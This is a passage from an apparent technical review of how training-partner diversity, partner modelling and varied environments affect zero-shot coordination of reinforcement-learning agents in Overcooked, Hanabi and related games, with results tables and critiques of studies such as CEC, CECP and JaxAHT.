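| FCP | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Finished self-play agents | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

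The result in the hunting game is convincing. In Overcooked, the spread is larger than the average, so a few good runs must account for most of PopGen's lead. CoMeDi's agents also did much better with two of the four Overcooked partners, which served soup but never fetched onions. They scored 141 and 112, while PopGen's agents scored 53 with each. PopGen's agents did best with a partner that filled and started the pot, averaging 341 compared with 81 for CoMeDi's.

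The zeros for FCP don't contradict its success with people. Teiletche and colleagues used 4 seeds, whereas Strouse and colleagues used 32. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked kitchen, serving soup made up 0% of the recorded actions of all 20 self-play agents, after rounding. An agent that has never trained with a partner that serves soup has had little reason to learn the other jobs. The test partners may also have favoured PopGen, because each follows a simple rule, such as "only hunt stags", that resembles the kind of behaviour a language model would describe.

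Descriptions can also differ more than the programs do. By the language model's assessment, the programs showed the intended behaviour in only 66% of their games on average. When the language model instead wrote a reward for each behaviour and reinforcement learning was used to train the partner, the figure was 43%. Agents trained with the programs also scored higher in all four games.

Teiletche and colleagues tested how many partners an agent needs by training Overcooked agents with one to eight different programs, repeating programs where necessary to keep the total at eight. With one or two different programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case reward rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. The average reward over all test partners rose by 34% with the addition of a fourth program and then levelled off, as did the diversity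 of the descriptions. FCP's scores levelled off only at about 32 seeds. Specifying roles directly may therefore require fewer partners than relying on chance, although the two experiments used different kitchens and test partners.

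## Does a more diverse population make agents better with strangers?

Most methods for building a training population assume that more variety is better. Strouse and colleagues, for example, reasoned that varied training conditions generally make agents more robust, so varied partners should make cooperation more robust too. The hypothesis is that a wider range of behaviour in training makes it more likely that some training partner needed the same response as a stranger the agent meets later, so the agent already knows what to do.

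### The coverage argument

Suppose each stranger follows one of ten equally common conventions, and an agent scores 1 with a partner whose convention it has practised and 0 with anyone else. If training covers four conventions, the agent averages 0.4. Adding a hundred partners who follow the same four conventions at different speeds or by different routes leaves the average at 0.4, while adding one partner with a fifth convention raises it to 0.5. How common each convention is also matters. If 90% of strangers follow the four conventions the agent knows, it averages 0.9, and training on the other six can add at most 0.1.

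Rahman, Cui and Stone formalise this argument in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023). A minimum coverage set is the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. In the game of ten identical doors, it has ten policies, one for each door, no matter how many ways there are to walk up to a door. Rahman and colleagues criticise existing diversity measures as rules of thumb, because it is unclear whether raising them makes agents more robust.

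*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* gives an example of useless variety in a game where teammates have to reach the same rewarded spot. An older method produced partners that differed only superficially, while BRDiv, the paper's method, produced partners that between them headed for every rewarded spot. Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they chose test partners for ZSC-Eval. A set of partners chosen for differences in their best responses required a wider range of skills than a set chosen for differences in the partners' own behavior.

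Coverage is not enough if the agent can't tell which partner it has. An agent that has practised with partners at all ten doors averages only 0.1 points in a single round, because it must choose before seeing what its partner does. With more rounds, the result depends on what the agent learned from its training partners. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, strangers never change doors, and the agent trained with partners at four of the doors. In the first round, it picks one of those four at random. If it can recognise only its four training partners, it averages 9.25 points with strangers at those doors and 0 with the rest, or 3.7 overall. If it has learned to copy its partner's last choice, it averages 9.1. A learner that finds a general rule can therefore do well with strangers whose conventions it has never practised, a possibility missing from the coverage argument.

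### Comparing methods on equal terms

*JaxAHT*, from September 2026, compared seven ways of producing partners, including FCP, BRDiv, CoMeDi, TrajeDi and ROTATE, on five tasks: two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. The benchmark was designed to keep better tuning or longer training from inflating a new method's lead over older ones.

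The researchers tried 140 combinations of settings for almost every method and task, and all 90 possible combinations for FCP. They chose the best combination using validation teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test. Each method then had the same total number of steps to train its partners and final agent, 195 million on four tasks and 390 million in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where learning is slower. The test teammates included hand-written programs, agents trained by several methods and, for some tasks, agents based on human play.

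ROTATE, CoMeDi and FCP were the strongest methods overall, and each came first on at least one task. FCP did well even though it varies partners only by changing the random seed and saving unfinished versions. TrajeDi was also more competitive than its later critics would suggest. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of training less strictly. The choice of settings also made a large difference to the scores. *JaxAHT*'s corresponding author, Caroline Wang, also led the work on ROTATE, so the benchmark is unlikely to have understated ROTATE's lead.

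FCP may succeed partly because its partners vary more than the simple way they are produced suggests. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared the actions that partners choose in the same situations and found that FCP's population was about as diverse as the one produced by the paper's own, newer method.

COLE, which keeps adding partners to fill gaps in how well a population cooperates, was often the weakest method. It did best with test teammates from ordinary self-play. According to *JaxAHT*, this is because COLE trains its partners only to score well, so it finds only the conventions that this goal leads to.

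The benchmark still doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the methods differ in other ways, such as whether the agent and its partners train together. This seemed to matter in Level-Based Foraging, where methods that complete the population before training the agent did notably worse on the larger grid than on the smaller one, while methods that train everyone together did about equally well on both. The test also favours BRDiv and CoMeDi, since they produced some of the test teammates.

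Training with varied partners could teach an agent skills that carry over from one partner to another, which would help even if the population didn't include the right convention. Such skills could explain why agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored best responses dedicated to a single partner, but longer training may be part of the reason. Each best response trained for 10 million steps, while agents trained on a finished population trained for at least 30 million.

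### More partners, or more to learn?

Wang and colleagues used ZSC-Eval to test the effect of population size. They trained FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and a method called HSP with populations of 12, 24 and 36 in nine Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained with larger populations generally did better, but the improvement was clear only in the three kitchens that offered several recipes. With one recipe there are fewer ways to divide the work, so 12 partners may cover most of them. Teiletche and colleagues likewise found that average reward rose little after the fourth distinct partner in their single-recipe kitchen.

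Wang and colleagues found that even self-play did well in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the most widely used kitchens, and that the methods hardly differed there. Researchers who test agents only in such kitchens could easily conclude that diversity is useless.

A small football game, in which the agent attacks alongside unfamiliar teammates, gives the clearest evidence that some variety is much better than none. The scores are shares of what a best response would earn:

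| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14–0.24 |
| E3T, which uses no population | 0.66 | 0.59–0.74 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69–0.84 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 |
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75–0.89 |

All five population methods score about four times as high as self-play, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them. E3T achieves most of that gain without a population, so a population is not the only way to avoid self-play's failure.

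### The most varied population did worst

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety itself is what matters, in which case the most varied population should produce the best agent. They built a population with a quality-diversity algorithm related to MAP-Elites. The algorithm searched for the best team of cooks in each of 1,000 cells, defined by how many onions and dishes the cooks picked up and how many ingredients they put in the pot.

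They then trained one agent with this population and others with populations from four existing methods, using the same learning algorithm each time. One of these methods, HSP, trains each partner with its own random mixture of rewards for tasks such as fetching onions. The table gives averages over six kitchens:

| Training population | Variety of skill | Variety of tasks performed | Loss when the partner changes | Score with unseen partners |
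|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the greatest variety of tasks and produced by far the worst agent. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between task variety and final score was −0.4. Without the quality-diversity population it was 0.2, so these results don't show that variety generally does harm. But one clear failure is enough to show that raising a measure of diversity doesn't always help.

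To look for an explanation, Hedayatian and colleagues tested whether the agents adjust to their partners. Each agent played some games with one training partner throughout and others in which a different training partner took over halfway. If an agent earns 100 points with the same partner and 70 when the partner changes, the loss of 30 suggests that it had adjusted to the first partner and was unprepared for the second. An agent that follows the same routine with everyone should lose no points when the partner changes.

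When the partner changed, the agent trained with HSP's partners lost the most performance, while the one trained with the quality-diversity population did slightly better. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that the latter may have learned to ignore its partners. The loss had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the final score, which they take as a sign that a useful population teaches an agent to model its partners.

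This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only five populations, a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The measure is also ambiguous, because an agent that recognised a new partner immediately would lose very little. HSP also had an advantage, because the test partners came from a very similar method.

The quality-diversity population also lacked variety in skill. The other populations include partners saved at different stages of training. In experiments by Strouse and colleagues, including such partners more than doubled the score with a human imitator. The quality-diversity search instead started from one trained network and changed only its last layer, so its partners may have performed different tasks while sharing many other habits.

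### Specialists

Variety can also be useless if it exists within each partner instead of between partners. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, separate the two with measures based on entropy, the quantity that MEP rewards. They used a version of Overcooked with several recipes and recorded which recipe each pair completed. Diversity is the entropy of the recipe over the whole population. Specialisation is the average entropy for a single partner, with a minus sign, so it is highest when every partner is predictable. Their sum is the mutual information, which measures how much the recipe reveals about who cooked it. With four recipes, three populations of four cooks would score as follows:

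| Population | Diversity | Specialisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cook the same dish every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each cook picks a dish at random every time | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Each cook always makes a different dish | 2 | 0 | 2 |

As a group, the random cooks behave in as many different ways as the specialists, but there are no differences between one random cook and another. An agent that trains with them therefore doesn't learn to adapt to different partners.

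A population of specialists can still be useless if they cooperate only with their own training partners. Charakorn and colleagues call this problem overfitness and measure it by pairing each specialist with an "oracle generalist", an ideal agent that can cooperate on every recipe. If the pairs succeed in 70% of games, the overfitness is 0.3. Dan, the cook who blocks the way unless his partner first turns round on the spot, would have an overfitness close to 1.

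Training with either unspecialised or overfit partners produced less robust agents. Training partners to be incompatible with one another, as LIPO does, made them diverse and specialised but also overfit. CoMeDi's mixed play reduced overfitting, but sometimes made partners less specialised. This trade-off may be one reason why neither approach performs best across the benchmarks.

*Diversity Is Not All You Need* proposes training a new partner to earn reward together with an overfit one. The new partner must get the old one to cooperate, so it learns the old one's speciality without learning to require a secret signal itself. A second version also trains the new partner to imitate the old one directly, which helps preserve diversity. The paper reports that agents trained with the new partners were more robust than agents trained with the original ones.

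### What the learner has to add

An agent that treats every partner alike gains little from a good training population. One way to prevent this is to give the agent an explicit model of its partner. *JaxAHT* compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with two methods that add such a model. LIAM compresses the history so far into a short description of the teammate and gives it to the policy as an extra input. MeLIBA does something similar and also trains the agent to improve this description as it learns more. All three agents had a memory.

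The results depended on the game. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO, and LIAM did better in one of the two kitchens. Partner models made almost no difference in Level-Based Foraging and substantially lowered the score in the small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that partner models help in Overcooked because the cooks take on complementary roles, so the right response to an onion carrier is very different from the right response to a server. Where ordinary memory is enough, the additional training goal may hurt performance.

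Memory can be enough because agents sometimes learn to model their partners without a component designed for it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it benefited from learning what each partner was good at.

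In tests with unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, these agents did better than agents without memory and agents that had trained with only one partner. They tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game its predictions were no better than chance, but they became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner.

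Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents with the full range of partners but did not let the agents assign jobs. The classifier learned much less from these agents' memories, even less than from those of agents trained with a single partner. This is the most direct evidence that a varied population does not by itself teach an agent to model others; the differences between partners must also affect what the agent should do.

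The agents could also adjust to a change of partner during a game, which they had practised in training. When a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients was replaced by one that was fast at serving, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work. Because agents can recover in this way, the loss after a change of partner, which Hedayatian and colleagues used as their measure, needs careful interpretation.

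In a further experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues hid everything from the agent except its own square, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Partners now differed in how often they acted at random, and the agent could detect this only through its own experiences and the team's rewards. With unfamiliar partners, the average number of soups per game was:

| Agent | Soups |
|---|---|
| Memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
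| Memory, trained with one partner | 5.80 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

Memory and varied partners both helped, and memory mattered more. But the partners differed only in speed or reliability, which is much simpler than differing in convention. Most human partners also wouldn't let an agent decide what they do at every step.

A network's implicit model of its partner is usually tied to the training task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes estimating what a partner can do so that the agent can reuse the estimate when the task changes. This approach doesn't require preparing a population of partners in advance.

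### The limits of learning from the record

Large sequence models seem well suited to this problem because they can learn a new task from examples without any change to their weights. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can adapt to a new partner in the same way, using two methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on records of other agents' learning, from their first attempts to expert play, so that its own play should improve as it continues such a record. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best next action from examples of earlier play.

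The experiments used OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked in which cooks see only part of the kitchen and the required recipe changes after each successful delivery. FCP, BRDiv, CoMeDi and a related method generated varied teammates for training, while the test teammates followed hand-written rules. Each test teammate kept the same policy throughout, so the agent only had to work out that policy.

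Both methods often scored below a random baseline with the unfamiliar teammates, and their scores did not improve as they played more episodes. Changing the length of the record or how the network used the teammate's actions did not solve the problem. An agent can score below random because a wrong delivery loses points, while an agent acting at random may rarely deliver anything. The flat scores are more worrying, since both methods are supposed to improve with experience.

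These results show that varied training partners do not guarantee adaptation, even for a network built to adapt. They do not rule out in-context adaptation in general, however. Both networks learned by imitating recorded play, whereas Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents learned by cooperating for reward and could explore how each partner behaved. Jing and colleagues also tested a larger change in teammates, from trained to hand-written ones.

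### Partners who adapt too

In almost all the experiments so far, the partner's policy was fixed, whereas people watch their partners and adapt. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) argue in *NestRL* that an agent trained with varied but fixed partners can do reasonably well without learning to adapt, by settling on behaviour that is acceptable to all of them. When two agents do adapt, they can keep reacting to each other without ever agreeing, like the two copiers who swap doors every round.

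No population can cover every adaptive partner. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that an agent using any learning method may fail to cooperate with some adaptive partners, even after playing the same coordination game with them many times. An agent therefore has to assume something about how its partners adapt.

NestRL assumes that the partner reasons one step less deeply than the agent. It starts with hand-written cooks that each follow a fixed plan. A group of partners learns to adapt to these cooks, and the final agent then trains with those partners, whose networks no longer change. This teaches the agent how its actions influence a partner that is trying to adapt to it, and when to wait or take the lead.

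The test was a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook, so the two cooks have to settle on the same one without talking. NestRL's agents succeeded more often than those from existing methods, both with unfamiliar adaptive programs and in a study with 25 people. The human study is small, and the method still needs someone to write the first set of cooks. But the results point to variety in how partners react as a kind of diversity that most populations lack.

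### Human strangers in Hanabi

Experiments with the card game Hanabi show how far results with one group of human strangers carry over to another. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents played with people of varying ability, as did human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. Everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before each move to hide that they were AI.

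Both agents scored higher than the experts overall. The agents generally did better with non-experts, but experts did clearly better with other experts. There were few games in each group, however. Experts probably rely on more shared conventions, so a partner who doesn't know those conventions loses more. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Overcooked, where existing methods did worse with expert partners and larger populations helped less with experts. They suspect these methods don't produce enough different kinds of expert, even when they produce more partners.

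Human studies like this are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players from a large collection of human games, about 100,000 according to *JaxAHT*. Researchers can test two- and three-player agents with these stand-ins only through a controlled evaluation service, which keeps the test partners out of the training population. Many Overcooked studies only partly achieve this separation.

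Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 human games for training, about 3% of that number. They kept the set small deliberately, because with enough recordings a designer could imitate the strangers directly and would hardly need a diverse population. The challenge tests how well a method can prepare for people when it has seen only a few of them play. It can't fully replace human trials, because a stand-in trained on recorded games may not adjust to an unusual partner as a person would.

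### When does another partner help?

Whether a new partner is worth adding depends on what the agent can learn from it. Suppose a designer has four candidates for a kitchen where the agent already knows some conventions, and measures these scores:

| Candidate | With its best response | With the agent now | With the agent after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a longer route to the pot | 100 | 95 | 96 |
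| Only carries onions | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Wanders about at random | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Stops work unless it sees a secret signal | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the onion carrier is clearly useful. The cook with the longer route behaves differently, but the agent already knows how to respond, so the difference doesn't matter. The wanderer isn't competent enough for any response to achieve much, though it would be worth including if strangers were likely to wander too. The cook with the secret signal may be competent with its own partner, but the agent can't realistically learn to work with it.

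How much an agent can learn from a partner changes during training, and a partner that is too difficult at first may be useful later. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* presents a method that generates partners during training and chooses those from which the agent can currently learn. The method doesn't need a population of partners made in advance, and the paper reports consistently strong results in Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked.

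Even the onion carrier is of limited use to an agent without memory, because the agent has to remember what its partner has been doing to tell an onion carrier from a cook who only serves soup. The game must also leave the agent enough time to use that knowledge. The designer can't work out from the scores in the table how many real strangers will carry onions.

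## Can varied tasks replace varied partners?

A designer who can't predict how strangers will behave could vary the game instead of the partners. For example, an agent trained in thousands of different kitchens in a cooking game might learn to cook with anyone, even if its only partner has been a copy of itself. If so, the designer wouldn't need to train a population of partners.

### Levels and partners, varied separately

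*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) studied varied tasks and varied partners in four games. These were Overcooked, a simplified Capture the Flag, a traffic game in which eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding, and a mixed-motive game in which six players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In one set of experiments, agents trained by self-play on 1 to 10,000 randomly generated levels (maps or kitchens). In another, populations of up to 8 agents (16 in Capture the Flag) trained together on a single level.

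More levels helped in all four games. The gap between scores on the training levels and on 100 new ones almost disappeared at around 1,000 levels. Larger populations raised scores in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but made no measurable difference in the other two games. These are the Elo ratings for agents trained on different numbers of Capture the Flag levels:

| Training levels | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
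|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a training level | 604 | 882 | 1,245 | 1,142 | 1,124 |
| Rating on new levels | 258 | 773 | 1,248 | 1,349 | 1,369 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 100 levels. Beyond that, agents still improved on new levels but got slightly worse on a level they had practised.

These experiments don't settle whether varied tasks or varied partners better prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. McKee and colleagues tested the populations only on the level where they had trained, and they never varied both tasks and partners at once. In new kitchens, agents that had trained in many kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners, but perhaps only because they were better at handling new kitchens.

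### One partner, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play but gives it a different environment in each episode.

The first test used the Dual Destination game, where two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point on every step and earn 3 points for each step on which they occupy different green squares. In the standard version, both squares are equally far from both agents. One pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another learns the reverse, so agents from different pairs can head for the same square.

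The CEC agents trained with random starting points and goals, and never saw the standard version. An agent that responds perfectly to either convention would lose 1 point on each of the first 3 steps and gain 2 points on each of the other 97, for a total of 191 out of 200, or 0.955. With unfamiliar partners in the standard version, CEC agents scored 0.931. FCP agents did worse there, although they had trained in that version with a population of partners, and they failed when the squares moved. Ordinary self-play agents failed in both tests.

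CEC did worse when the game had more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares so a pair could split up across the two squares of either colour, which gave four working arrangements instead of two. CEC's score in the standard layout fell by more than half, to 0.404, but was still higher than those of population training (0.251) and self-play (0.083).

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five usual kitchens, places pots, ingredients, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It checks that the cooks can reach what they need, and it can produce about 10^17 kitchens. They kept the five usual kitchens for testing.

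Every method trained for 3 billion steps. CEC spread these over many kitchens, while the other methods trained separately in each of the five test kitchens. CEC still had a higher average cross-play score in the test kitchens than self-play, FCP or E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself. In 100 other new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in a single test kitchen raised its score there but lowered it in the new kitchens.

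### Soups and satisfaction

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half for the Counter Circuit kitchen and half for Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with them than FCP did (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested.

The participants ranked the methods differently. Over seven questions on topics such as adaptability and frustration, they rated CEC above all the rival methods. The version with extra training in the test kitchen scored significantly higher than both E3T and FCP (p < 0.01 for each). CEC agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents went along with people's plans even when the plans were poor, which would make them pleasant partners but lead to fewer soups.

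### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Changing the layout could prevent brittle habits in two ways. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can memorise a route, such as three steps left, then up to the pot. When the pot moves every game, the agent has to look at where things are, including its partner. Random layouts also make some choices less arbitrary. If one green square is nearer to red and the other nearer to blue, both agents can see who should go where, much as the agents in the lever game could single out the 0.9-point lever.

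Recordings from Counter Circuit fit this explanation. Two self-play agents had learned to circle the kitchen in opposite directions and struggled to work together. A CEC agent could work with either and spent most of its time near the pots, ingredients and serving point instead of following one route.

But CEC agents may do better just because they have seen more situations, not because they have learned to coordinate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game to separate the two explanations. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Every button lights an even-numbered lamp for one animal and an odd-numbered lamp for the other. Bob sees the lamp and guesses the animal, so the two don't need to agree on a code. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the lamps that his own Alice used. A Bob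 trained with random button presses guessed correctly with every partner.

They then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. Ten separately trained agents played one another, and the researchers saved every tenth state from these games. Each agent continued to train only with its own copy, but started its games from the saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. In the three kitchens where self-play agents normally do badly with strangers, the average scores were:

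| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, new partner | With saved states, own copy | With saved states, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in these kitchens come from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a gap of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring and the saved states came from games with the same agents that were later used as test partners. Still, a good score in Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent can handle a partner with different conventions, whether the agent was trained with CEC or with a population.

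OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked, makes communication necessary. In its six new test kitchens, typically only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to tell the other. Training from saved states was no longer enough. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with new partners, and training from saved states raised the score with new partners only to −55. FCP, which trains an agent with varied partners, had the highest cross-play score in four of the six kitchens, but it never averaged more than 46. Varied partners seem to help more than varied situations when cooks need a shared code, but neither came close to solving the problem.

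### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues tried to add varied partners to CEC by using E3T's method, with a partner that acted at random half the time. The average cross-play score in the five usual kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that learning with a noisy partner in constantly changing kitchens needed a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* later reported success with a different combination, called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Training has two stages:

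1. Train six partners separately with CEC, and keep an early, a middle and a late version of each.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them in randomly generated kitchens.

The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and the action it is about to take. The next state depends partly on the partner's action, so the agent can predict it well only if it anticipates what the partner will do.

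CECP's partners therefore have consistent habits, unlike a cook who makes random moves, and they don't change while the agent is learning. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. The paper did not combine that task with random partners, so it's unclear how much the task and the consistent partners each contributed.

The paper's foraging game provides the clearest evidence that varied tasks can't fully replace varied partners. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only while both stand on the same one. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new they earned only about half as much as CECP agents. This is probably because some conventions work in every layout. For example, "meet at the upper goal" makes sense wherever the goals are, but fails with a partner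 that has learned to meet at the left one.

Conventions also persisted in the changing kitchens. When separately trained CEC agents were in the same corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some went clockwise and others anticlockwise.

CECP had the best average cross-play score in the five usual kitchens, though it hadn't trained in them, and it also beat CEC in 100 other new kitchens. In a human study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP earned the highest scores in both kitchens, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. However, the study left out E3T, which had outscored CEC in the 2025 human study.

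CECP agents seem to adjust to a partner's skill. A classifier that read an agent's memory could tell early, middle and late partners apart, and became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearer pot needs two more and the farther pot needs one. The agent tends to use the nearer pot with a skilled partner, but with a weak one it tends to go to the farther pot, which ensures that at least one soup starts cooking.

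Before CECP, a 2025 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* had already varied partners and kitchens successfully by choosing them together. Its partners are also partly random copies of the agent, which suggests that such partners can be useful in changing kitchens if the training process selects them carefully.

The choice of training kitchens also matters. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. According to Jha and colleagues, those agents did poorly with new partners, and some of their training kitchens may have been impossible to solve. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 solvable kitchens and found that choosing among them by the team's score worked better than choosing by regret, which had worked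 well for mazes.

### What each kind of variety costs

CEC needs no population, and one training run covers every kitchen, but that run is long. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about 44 hours for CEC's 3 billion steps. FCP took just over 3 hours per kitchen, including its population, because it trained for only 30 million steps at a time. At those rates, CEC takes less total training time only if the agent has to work in 14 or more kitchens.

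Their cross-play scores also contradict the earlier comparison:

| Kitchen | FCP | CEC | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 479 | 251 | 493 |

FCP beat CEC in four of the five kitchens. FCP had trained in all five, but it had the same advantage in the 2025 experiments, where it lost to CEC. It is unclear why the results differ, so CEC's lead over population training may depend on how researchers implement the methods.

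Kang and colleagues' State-Blocked Coordination produces varied partners by changing the environment. It penalises a partner for coming close to certain states, such as being at a particular spot, so the partner has to find another way to cook. The main agent trains with these partners in the normal kitchen, without information about which states they are avoiding. This took about two and a half hours per kitchen. The method's lead may be somewhat inflated, because its developers tuned it for each kitchen.

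CECP uses the most compute of these methods. Six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion steps, for a total of 21 billion, seven times as many as CEC. Each stage took about a day on a cluster of powerful GPUs. The final agent trained no longer than a CEC agent, but the comparison doesn't show how well CEC would perform after 21 billion steps. Jha and colleagues report that CEC was still improving when they stopped training.

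### How new are the new tasks?

The new kitchens resemble those used in training. CEC and CECP both trained in kitchens with the same walls as the five test kitchens, and the cooks always make the same onion soup. The Dual Destination and foraging games each put two agents on a small grid with a few goal squares. None of these studies tests whether agents that learn to cooperate in one game can cooperate in another. DeepMind did vary the games in XLand, but it tested its agents with only a few unfamiliar co-players.

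The kitchens also rarely require the cooks to communicate. Neither CEC nor CECP was tested in OvercookedV2, where a cook may have to work out during the game what an unfamiliar partner's signals mean. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* names OvercookedV2 as a possible next test.

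## What do populations teach when interests only partly conflict?

In mixed-motive games, unlike the cooking games, an agent's best response to a partner may be to exploit it. An agent trained with a varied population can therefore learn whom to exploit as well as whom to cooperate with.

Three two-player games show how much the right move depends on who else is playing. The table gives one player's points, using the payoffs in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023):

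| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, the best response is to do what the other player does, while in chicken it is to do the opposite. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to defect whatever the other player does.

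In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, the best strategy depends on the co-player. A player using "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds with such a player, an agent that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104, while an agent that always cooperates earns 300. With a partner that always cooperates, always defecting earns 500. If neither player knows when the game will end, two tit-for-tat players can be in equilibrium at 3 points a round, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at 1 point a round, and training can end at either.

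### Strangers in Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, test agents in games like these by separating the physical game from the players in it. The substrate is the map, the objects and the rules. The focal population is the set of agents under test, and the background population is a set of co-players that the designers trained beforehand. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test.

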